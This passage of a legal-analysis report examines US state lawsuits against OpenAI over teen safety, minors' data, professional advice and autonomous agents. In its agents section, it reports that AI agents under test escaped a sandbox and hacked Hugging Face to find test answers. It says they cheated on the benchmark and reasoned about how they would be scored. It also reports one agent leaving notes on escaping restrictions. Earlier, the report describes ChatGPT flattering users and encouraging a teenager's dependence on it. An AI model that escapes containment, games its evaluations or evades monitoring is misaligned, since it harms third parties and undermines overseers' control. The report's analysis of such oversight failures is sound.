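The sharpest dispute is over parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four teenagers in crisis. They talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. In the longer tests, which ran for weeks, the Institute received four alerts. Of two that came before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after.

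The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation was that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" too early.

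That delay could explain why old accounts produced alerts and new ones did not. But the Institute checked its records and found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. Writing on the Institute's behalf in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says it saw failures "well beyond that window". The Institute has not published how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours and how many for less, which would do much to settle whether the delay explains the missing alerts.

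OpenAI updated its help page to mention the three-hour delay only after it had reviewed the Institute's draft. Before that, a parent who had just linked an account would have had no reason to think that the alerts were not yet working.

#### Age prediction, breaks and friendliness

The Institute also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds' and had testers behave like younger teenagers. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to ChatGPT for Teens.

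The test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version of ChatGPT after telling it her age. It does not prove that age prediction fails, because OpenAI says the system may need two weeks. In June, OpenAI had told the Washington Examiner that it defaulted to its more protective experience when it was not confident about a user's age. The states could compare that statement with OpenAI's records of how it treated such accounts.

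Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none when they spent three hours in ChatGPT but kept starting new chats, which suggests that the reminders depend on the length of a chat rather than the total time a teenager spends in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's manner had hardly changed either. It told testers its favourite colour. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", in the same words before and after the launch. In the middle of a conversation about hearing voices, it asked the supposed teenager which of two replies they preferred. OpenAI was still collecting approval ratings from someone who seemed to be in a psychotic episode. Feedback of this kind had helped to make its model sycophantic in 2025.

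These results are limited because all the testers worked from the San Francisco area and the Institute did not measure how often its reviewers agreed. OpenAI says the tests do not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children but receives money from OpenAI, so it had reasons to favor or oppose the company. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors before publication.

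### If the incidents happened before August 2026

The Associated Press pointed out that all the incidents in the eight complaints may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Many of the incidents in Florida's suit involve the retired model GPT-4o, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. OpenAI can therefore argue that the states are suing over a product that no longer exists.

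That argument is a weak defense against claims about past conduct. If OpenAI misled parents in 2024, a court can still impose penalties even if the product had improved by 2026. However, the rules of evidence in most states prevent a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that a company was negligent, partly to avoid discouraging companies from fixing problems. The plaintiff can usually still cite the measure to show that a safer design was possible, if the company denies it.

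The timing matters more for court orders about the future, because a judge asked to change how ChatGPT works will want evidence about the current version, and conversations from 2025 are poor evidence of that. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The Institute's tests are their best public support for this, particularly on alerts and crisis referrals. Oregon also sued OpenAI over child safety in November, three months after the launch (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

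ChatGPT for Teens also does not protect adults. The new protections would not have applied to Nelson, who was 18 when he first asked about drugs and 19 when he died. Nor would they have applied to Brooks, Soelberg or the man accused of the Florida State shooting, who were all adults.

The launch may also have given the states new statements to challenge. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was "adding" alerts about eating disorders, but according to the Institute, they did not start until 10 September. OpenAI could say it was describing a plan, but a parent who read the announcement and linked an account that week could reasonably have believed the alerts were already on.

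## Claims about children's data, professional advice and older users

Arkansas, Montana and Nebraska have laws specifically for protecting minors online. Claims under these laws depend more on what data OpenAI collected, how it designed ChatGPT and what it knew about its users' ages than on what it said about safety.

### Minors' data and consent

A teenager who uses ChatGPT gives OpenAI her account details, everything she types or uploads and sometimes her location. Arkansas alleges that the company broke state law by collecting, using and keeping this data. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Montana alleges that OpenAI gathered minors' data, including their precise location, without consent. The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the same subject in federal court in California, Bernard and Hendrix reported.

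Training may be the most important use of this data, because a company that deletes a stored chat cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. OpenAI has by default used consumers' conversations to improve its models, though users can opt out. Its parental controls let a parent opt out for a teenager whose account is linked.

Since 2000, federal law has required online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. The three state laws also cover teenagers, but OpenAI's duties depend partly on whether it knows a user's age. It can learn this from the birth date the user enters, its age-prediction software or what the user says in a chat.

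| | Arkansas | Montana | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for minors took effect | 1 July 2026 | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2026, with wider coverage from 17 July 2026 |
| Ages covered | Under 17 | Under 18 | Under 18 |
| When duties apply | The service is directed at minors, or the company actually knows a user's age | The company knows a user is a minor or wilfully disregards it | The company knows a user is a minor, including by inference |
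| Main limit on data | Notice and consent; no collection for targeted advertising | Consent for targeted advertising, sale or profiling | Only the minimum the service needs |
| Main limit on design | None | Consent for features that significantly prolong use | No dark patterns; tools to limit use |

### Arkansas's privacy act

Arkansas legislators unanimously passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act in April 2025. They modelled it on a proposed federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Little Rock, Minor Rights*. The act took effect in July 2026, so the state's claim under it could cover only 15 weeks of conduct. Kentucky moved faster against Character Technologies, suing eight days after Kentucky's own privacy law took effect, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

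The act applies to services "directed at" children or teenagers, and to companies with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting minors' data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these companies must give proper notice and get consent, and they cannot collect the data for targeted advertising at all.

Arkansas accuses OpenAI of collecting teenagers' data for advertising. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not show them to users who said they were under 18 or whom its software predicted to be minors. If OpenAI kept that promise, the state will need internal records showing that the company collected teenagers' data for advertising anyway.

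The state also says that OpenAI lacked proper age checks and kept children's data too long, Stan reported. The act doesn't require companies to verify ages, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, which weakens the first claim. Arkansas may have a stronger argument under the "directed at" test, because OpenAI could hardly deny that part of its service was aimed at teenagers after it launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. For the seven weeks before the launch, the state may have to prove that OpenAI knew particular users were under 17.

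OpenAI normally keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it. The company could argue that people want their old conversations. Arkansas could reply that OpenAI should not keep a 14-year-old's account of a bad week for years just because she never thought to delete it.

### Montana's limit on features that prolong use

Montana's privacy law dates from 2023, and the legislature later added protections for minors that took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026). The state therefore has just over a year of conduct to examine under those protections.

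The Montana Legislature's *Duties of controllers* (2025) requires a company to take reasonable care to avoid a "heightened risk of harm to minors" if it "actually knows or willfully disregards" that a user is a minor. Wilful disregard is easier to prove than knowledge. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, people with adult accounts told ChatGPT they were 13 and stayed in the adult version. If OpenAI's records show that this happened to real children, Montana could argue that the company ignored what they had said. OpenAI could answer that users joke and role-play, and that its software needs time to estimate a user's age.

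The law's most unusual rule requires a company to get consent before it adopts any design feature that would "significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of its service, according to Montana's complaint, as quoted by Zweifel-Keegan. Parents must consent for younger children, but teenagers can consent for themselves.

This rule suits the states' complaint about engagement better than a general ban on deception does, because Montana doesn't have to show that OpenAI hid the feature. The state must still identify a feature, and plausible examples are ChatGPT's offers to do more at the end of replies and its memory of past conversations. Sycophancy is a harder case because it can emerge from training without anyone building it as a feature.

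The state also has to show that the feature made a significant difference to minors' use. It could use OpenAI's A/B tests to show this if the company can separate the results by age. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering reportedly brought test users back more often, but it came five months too early for this rule to apply.

A win for Montana on this point could have only a modest effect, because OpenAI might be able to comply by asking teenagers for permission. Many would probably click "yes" without reading the question.

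### Nebraska's design code

Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, described the suit as an application of "authority we have had for decades" (Stanton, 2026, *Nebraska Joins Lawsuit Accusing OpenAI of Harming Children*). That fairly describes the state's general consumer statutes, but its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which KVSH lists among the laws in the suit, took effect only in January 2026.

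The original act, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025), probably didn't cover OpenAI. It applied only to companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, and OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions and business customers. According to the legal news site LexBlog, the governor signed an amendment in April 2026 that took effect on 17 July. The law firm Loeb & Loeb says the act now covers companies that earn most of their revenue from online services and meet its other conditions. Nebraska can therefore probably use the act only against OpenAI's conduct in the 13 weeks before the state sued.

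For users it knows to be under 18, a company must:

- collect and keep only the data needed for the parts of the service they knowingly use, and use it for nothing else
- let them limit their time and switch off unnecessary features that encourage use
- set these protections to the highest level by default
- send no push notifications at night or during school hours
- avoid dark patterns.

The first rule could make it difficult for OpenAI to train models on teenagers' chats. ChatGPT has to process a student's question to help with her essay, but it can do that without OpenAI using the question to train a future model. OpenAI could argue that training improves the service she uses, but the rule's wording favours Nebraska because it refers to the "specific elements" of a service that the minor has chosen to use.

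Nebraska's definition of a dark pattern covers an interface that has the "effect" of substantially impairing a user's choices, so the state may not have to prove intent. But the definition refers to a "user interface", and a court would have to decide whether that includes the way ChatGPT talks or only buttons, menus and settings.

The act also counts a company's inferences as knowledge. Once OpenAI's age-prediction software has classified someone as a minor, the company cannot rely on an adult birth date she entered. That gives OpenAI a reason not to improve the software, because the rules would then apply to more of its users. The act restricts the profiling of known minors, so OpenAI might have to explain why it needs to keep analysing a teenager's behaviour after it has worked out her age.

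### Court rulings on similar laws

Courts have blocked many state laws about minors online, usually after lawsuits by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. By June 2026 they had blocked three Arkansas laws on social media, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). The firm's survey recorded no challenge to the Arkansas, Montana and Nebraska laws that the states are using against OpenAI.

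The closest precedent is a March 2026 ruling on California's design code by a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. The court let the state enforce the code's rules on age estimation and data use but continued to block its restrictions on dark patterns. If other judges follow that approach, the data claims against OpenAI will be more likely to survive than the claims about manipulative design. However, California worded its restrictions differently from Montana and Nebraska, and the ruling doesn't bind state courts in any of the three states.

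NetChoice has also begun to lose more often. Loeb & Loeb noted that a federal appeals court restored Ohio's parental-consent law for social media in June 2026 and that South Carolina's design code remained in force despite a challenge.

### Medical, legal and accounting advice

Arizona's claim that ChatGPT gives unlicensed and often inaccurate professional advice applies to users of any age. Nobody disputes that ChatGPT has no licence, so the argument will mostly be about accuracy and harm.

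OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. It also said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Arizona can argue that OpenAI invited people to seek health advice from ChatGPT even though its own rules discouraged it.

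#### Medical accuracy

Some of the strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. However, OpenAI helped run the study, and the tool advised trained staff who could reject a bad suggestion.

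Researchers led by the University of Oxford tested how people fare when they use chatbots for medical advice, which is more relevant to Arizona's case. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, including one based on GPT-4o, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than the people without a chatbot.

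The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, found that users often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and their questions to users may be better, but a high score on a medical exam would not show that they had solved this problem.

A second study in *Nature Medicine* that month tested ChatGPT Health itself. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 cases and found that the product underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of the emergencies. Real patients might describe their symptoms differently from the written cases. Still, a person who waits a day with a condition that needs immediate treatment could suffer the kind of injury that an unfairness claim requires.

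#### Legal and tax accuracy

ChatGPT has done better on legal research. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put about 200 questions to ChatGPT, specialised legal products and lawyers working without AI. ChatGPT answered about 80 per cent accurately, and the lawyers about 70 per cent. Clients can, however, complain to a regulator about a careless lawyer.

Chatbots have also invented court cases that lawyers and members of the public then cited to judges. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had catalogued more than 1,000 court cases involving such AI errors by spring 2026. His list covers several chatbots and many countries. It doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many people used a chatbot for legal work without such errors.

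The states also complain about poor tax advice, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. In July 2025 Column Tax, which makes tax-filing software, reported that the leading AI models it tested correctly calculated fewer than a third of a set of simplified US tax returns. The models misread tax tables and got eligibility rules wrong. AI models have improved greatly since then, so this figure probably understates what ChatGPT could do by October 2026. If the states find taxpayers who followed bad advice, their losses should be easy to measure from the bills the tax authority sent them.

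An unfairness test weighs harm against benefits, so accuracy alone won't decide the claim. Many people who ask ChatGPT about a rash or an eviction cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer. Arizona would have a stronger case if it showed that people did worse with ChatGPT than they would have without it. The Oxford study found no clear benefit for the public, but it didn't establish that chatbots generally left people worse off.

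### Whether software can practise a profession

Judges have long distinguished general information from advice about one person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, partly because its author had no personal relationship with readers. ChatGPT is more personal than a book, since it prompts users for details about their circumstances and adapts its answers.

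Courts have applied these rules to software before. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that selling the program Quicken Family Lawyer was unauthorised legal practice. Within months the state legislature changed the law to permit such programs if they carried a clear warning. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about a website that chose bankruptcy exemptions for customers and filled in their forms. The court held the business behind the website responsible, so it didn't need to treat the software as a person.

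In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had settled. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

The argument is weakest for accounting. States generally let only licence holders call themselves certified public accountants or audit accounts, but most let anyone give tax advice or prepare a return. Arizona would have trouble calling ChatGPT's tax guidance unfair just because it is unlicensed, since an unlicensed person there could legally charge for the same help.

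Arizona may avoid much of this argument by suing under its Consumer Fraud Act. It can present the lack of a licence as one reason the advice is risky, without proving that OpenAI illegally practised medicine or law. The state would still need to explain what OpenAI should do. If a judge ordered ChatGPT to refuse every medical question, people would lose useful advice as well as dangerous advice. A narrower order could require ChatGPT to recommend urgent care when symptoms call for it, or to check legal citations before giving them.

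### Older residents

Iowa emphasises harm to older people in its petition and says that OpenAI actively targets them, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The state cites the Older Adults AI Skills Jam, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 in *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life*. The company and a technology-training organisation affiliated with AARP, a large membership group for older Americans, offered free ChatGPT workshops to 1,000 people in ten cities. They suggested using ChatGPT to plan a trip, understand a confusing bill or spot a scam.

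This matters because the Iowa Legislature's *Additional civil penalty for consumer frauds committed against older individuals*, a section of state law, lets a court add up to $5,000 to the ordinary penalty for each violation committed against an older person. FindLaw's copy of the section defines an older person as someone aged 60 or over. It requires judges to consider whether the company wilfully disregarded that person's rights, whether it knew or should have known that its conduct was directed at an older person, and whether age or poor health made the victim substantially more vulnerable.

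The workshops help Iowa show that OpenAI was deliberately seeking older customers. They are poor evidence of wilful disregard, because OpenAI presented them as lessons in using ChatGPT safely and they took place only a month before the suit. Iowa would have a better argument if the instructors had encouraged people to rely on ChatGPT for health or financial advice without explaining that it makes mistakes.

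Iowa can prove ordinary deception without finding a person who was misled, but it will probably need evidence about older Iowans to win the extra penalty. Arkansas wants an additional $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, Stan reported, so it may need similar evidence. The 60-year-old who poisoned himself after reportedly consulting ChatGPT would meet Iowa's age requirement, but he lived in Washington state. Researchers have studied chatbots' effects on teenagers and working-age adults more than on people over 60.

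### Weakened critical thinking

The states also allege that ChatGPT damages critical thinking. Florida made a similar allegation of "cognitive harm" in June, according to the Associated Press.

The most widely publicised study only weakly supports this claim. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed less connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting their own work. Only 18 people returned for the final session, and lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't show lasting damage.

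An experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey is more useful. Researchers led by Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania let some of them practise mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. These students solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than classmates who had no chatbot, but scored 17 per cent worse than those classmates on a later exam taken without it. The study, published in 2025, measured learning in one subject, so it doesn't show that students became worse at thinking in general.

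Other students in the experiment used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of complete answers. They did even better during practice, and their exam scores were about the same as those of students without a chatbot. The states could use this result to argue that OpenAI had a safer design available. OpenAI could respond that ChatGPT for Teens already encourages students to work through their homework. The states would then want to know how easily a student can still get the answer.

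## Claims about autonomous AI agents and self-improving models

The eight suits mostly concern conversations with ChatGPT, but they also accuse OpenAI of losing control of its AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent is given a goal and works towards it on a computer in many steps, for example by searching the web or writing and running programs.

A developer can use one model for both purposes by giving it different tools. According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI began adding a system of autonomous agents called Dots to ChatGPT on 1 October 2026, two weeks before the states sued. ChatGPT's customers therefore have a practical reason to care whether OpenAI can control its agents.

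The states connect the agents to ChatGPT through OpenAI's claims about its safety testing. They also say the agents wrote themselves new instructions, the Associated Press reported.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. AI companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and what protections it needs. The models, running as agents, were supposed to stay inside a sandbox with no open access to the internet. They got out and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

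The fullest account of the break-in is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and most of the agents' discussion during the break-in concerned those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer through an easier form of cheating. They wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

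| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage in OpenAI's research systems, and the company opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the affected system, and agents get out again |
| From 10 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
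| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material to a public page. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other tests had accessed a few more. The agents also damaged the security of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

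Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation into the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The states can still sue without Hugging Face's support, but praise from the victim makes it harder to portray OpenAI as indifferent to the damage.

OpenAI and the attorneys general of 15 states disagree about how the company learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said its security team had discovered the unusual activity "internally", and later wrote that it had notified Hugging Face. The attorneys general say that OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Both accounts may be partly right, since Hugging Face could have found the break-in first without knowing who was behind it. Either way, OpenAI took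 more than a week to connect its agents to the break-in.

In its August account, OpenAI made several admissions that the states can use. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. The company has software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

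### The letter from 15 states

On 3 August 2026, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Of the eight states that sued in October, all but Arizona and West Virginia signed the letter. All the signatories were Republicans, according to Fox Business's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

The attorneys general made three demands:

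- OpenAI should preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about earlier intrusions by its agents and any staff complaints about weak safeguards.
- It should not punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct.
- It should immediately stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks, until it could show that it was able to run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

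They also listed warning signs from press reports. One agent had apparently left notes telling future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and in some earlier tests monitoring systems had been disconnected. Some of this came from unnamed sources, so the states would need the underlying records to prove it. In its August account, OpenAI confirmed that staff had missed early signs, but it did not confirm every sign in the letter.

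OpenAI was free to refuse the demand to stop testing, because it came in a letter and not a court order. The demand for records matters more, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence when it had reason to expect a lawsuit, and OpenAI clearly had reason to expect one after 3 August.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the attorneys general publicly. In the Iowa Attorney General's Office announcement, Bird complained that the company had "downplayed the severity of this breach", and the long report that followed three weeks later partly addressed that complaint. OpenAI said it had paused some training and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would do what its developers intended. It did not promise to stop testing hacking ability, and some research was already resuming under tighter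 controls.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had also signed the letter. In late August he subpoenaed OpenAI over the events that led to the hack, MLex (2026) reported.

### How the break-in becomes a consumer claim

The simplest claim is that OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed a month after the eight suits, makes this claim most clearly. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI made that promise without exceptions before July, its admission that its monitoring software was not running would be strong evidence against the company.

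OpenAI says that before the incident it was monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. The exact wording will matter, because a claim to monitor "many" runs could have been true even though OpenAI was not monitoring this test.

Since OpenAI announced the break-in so quickly, Arizona's concealment theory may depend on events in late May, when a team first saw an agent on the internet. The state would have to show that OpenAI understood what the team had seen. The company says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communications were. This reflects poorly on its management, but it is also a defence to a claim that requires intent.

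Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. Iowa is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act, so it may be treating the tests themselves as an unfair practice. It would then have to show an injury but not a false statement.

Proving injury could be difficult for Iowa. Its definition refers only to a practice that "causes" injury, while federal law also covers practices that are likely to injure consumers. The known victims of the July break-in are technology companies and their account holders. Stanciuc reported that the states say OpenAI's agents also hacked government systems, but no public evidence shows that an Iowan lost anything. Iowa could argue that its residents use Hugging Face or depend on services built with Hugging Face's models, but it would still have to identify what they lost.

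Idaho makes the largest claim, counting "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" as part of the "irreparable harm" that the public has suffered. This treats a future danger as an injury that has already happened, and a consumer protection statute offers no obvious way to assign it a dollar value.

Judges often require "irreparable harm" before they grant an injunction, because money can make up for other kinds of harm later. Idaho may therefore be using the phrase to explain why a court should act now instead of awarding damages after a disaster.

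OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and wrote that its models were approaching abilities that could allow a real loss of control. California also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These statements show that informed people consider the risk real, but not how likely it is or whether the break-in brought civilisation any closer to collapse.

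### Whether an internal test can deceive consumers

MLex found observers divided over whether consumer protection law covers internal tests of products that a company does not sell. For comparison, if a fire in a paint company's laboratory burns down the house next door, the neighbour can sue for negligence, but the fire would not normally mean that the company had deceived people who bought its paint.

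OpenAI can make the same argument. It says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. No customer used the model or saw an advertisement for it. If agents break into another company's computers, the laws on negligence and computer crime seem to fit better than a law about honest selling.

The states' best reply is that OpenAI used its safety testing to sell a product. Their case would then be about what OpenAI told customers, and the test would be evidence that those statements were misleading. Similarly, the paint company's buyers could complain if it had advertised a fireproof laboratory, but they would still have to show that the claim mattered to them.

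The security of OpenAI's tests probably matters more to people who use agents than to parents choosing a homework helper. A customer who lets an agent into his email or company files relies on it to stay within its limits. Even before Dots, OpenAI sold agents, including Codex, which writes software. A business deciding whether to connect Codex to its computers would want to know that other OpenAI agents had exceeded such limits.

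OpenAI's own description of the tests also helps the states. The company says it runs them partly to decide which safeguards a model needs at release, so the tests are a step in making its products. One of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. Its agents repeated part of the attack and copied some of the private material, although OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this kind of test, which supports its argument that the product differed greatly from the models it tested.

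In some states, the answer could depend on the wording of the statute. Arizona and Iowa require a connection to a sale or advertisement, which fits a claim about OpenAI's safety statements much better than a claim about the tests alone. Nebraska and West Virginia define trade more broadly, to include commerce "directly or indirectly affecting the people" of the state, so a judge there could more easily treat product research as part of a company's trade.

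Data security cases offer a partial precedent. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of hundreds of thousands of guests. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could challenge the company's weak security as an unfair practice. The guests had not bought computer security, but Wyndham's carelessness with their card numbers harmed them. OpenAI will point out that its own customers lost no data.

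On current evidence, the claim that OpenAI gave misleading assurances looks sound if the states can find clear enough assurances. A claim that OpenAI cheated consumers through the tests themselves looks weak. Iowa's separate count may depend on which of these claims it resembles.

### The request to bar self-improving models

The states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that they are safe, according to Stanciuc. Xinhua attributes this demand to only "some" of the suits and says the condition is that OpenAI prove the models are aligned with human values.

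The request reflects a concern that each generation of AI could help build a better one, speeding up progress while people understand less and less of it. If an early model had a dangerous tendency, such as cheating when a task was too hard, its successors could inherit it. California calls this process recursive self-improvement, the usual term, and alleges that OpenAI is trying to achieve it quickly.

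A judge would first need a definition, because "self-improving" could describe almost any modern model or none that is on sale.

| Possible definition | What a ban would cover |
|---|---|
| A model that learns from its own successful attempts during training | Nearly every leading model |
| A model that writes code or runs experiments for AI researchers | OpenAI's coding agents and much of its daily research |
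| A model that builds its successor while people approve the main steps | Some advanced research, with disputes over what counts as approval |
| A model that changes itself or trains a successor without anyone's approval | Probably no product now on sale |

A court order that used the broadest definition of a self-improving model would shut down ordinary AI development, while one that used the narrowest might prohibit only something OpenAI could say it does not do. The states probably want something in between, but a court has to tell a defendant clearly what it may not do, particularly when it can be punished for disobeying. If an order prohibited models that make "a substantial contribution" to their successors, the parties would dispute how much is substantial.

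#### What would prove that a model is aligned

Researchers can show that a model behaves badly by observing it misbehave, but showing that it will behave well is much harder because they cannot test every situation. The Hugging Face agents had also reasoned about how OpenAI would score them. A model that does this could learn to behave well during tests and differently elsewhere.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement shows why the standard of proof matters. Suppose a model attacked other computers in 1 per cent of its test runs, and new safeguards cut this to 0.01 per cent. In a million runs, it would still attack other computers about 100 times. Whether that is safe enough depends on how serious the attacks are and how quickly somebody stops them, and there is no agreed scientific standard for deciding.

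A court could appoint outside examiners, as Arkansas wants, and would have some experience to draw on. After the break-in, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour and publish their own report. But they were investigating a past incident, and certifying a future model would be far more uncertain.

#### Whether a state judge could supervise it

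Judges regularly appoint experts to help them supervise matters they do not understand. The 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's code and staff. Microsoft had agreed to that arrangement, and the experts checked its compliance with fairly specific duties. If a court ordered a company to prove that a model is aligned, the appointed experts would have to invent the standard as well as apply it.

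If several courts issued such orders and disagreed about OpenAI's evidence, the strictest judge would in effect decide what the company could develop for the whole world, because OpenAI cannot sensibly build a separate model for each state.

A narrower order would be easier to enforce, and OpenAI's own rules already cover much of what it would require. Since the break-in, the company has required monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A judge could put rules like these into an injunction and check compliance from the records. The rules would make it more likely that somebody noticed a misaligned model, though they would not prove that any model was aligned.

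The states can argue that OpenAI's voluntary pause shows the company can stop and look for more evidence before continuing. OpenAI can respond that it paused without a court order and at considerable cost.

### Florida's request for a temporary injunction

Florida went further before the eight states sued. On 28 September 2026, soon after its case returned to state court, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. The order would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

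Some headlines were broader than the request, which would apparently let adults keep using the existing ChatGPT. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) described a pause on new models until further safety measures were in place.

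Florida's proposed ban covers more models than a ban on self-improving ones, since it would apply to any new model without outside guardrails. It could also take effect much sooner, because a temporary injunction binds a defendant before trial. For that reason, judges usually ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm. The part about minors concerns a product that Floridians use, but for the part about new models, the state has to connect OpenAI's research to harm that is likely to reach Florida before a trial could take place.

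Uthmeier says that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). In its August account, OpenAI admitted only that its controls had failed in a particular set of tests, then described the stronger ones it was introducing. A judge could doubt that the new controls are good enough, but that would be the judge's conclusion from the evidence, not an admission by OpenAI.

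The September reports describe Florida's request but no ruling on it. A ruling would be the best early sign of how a state judge might respond to the eight states' demand, though it would not bind courts outside Florida.

### California's suit

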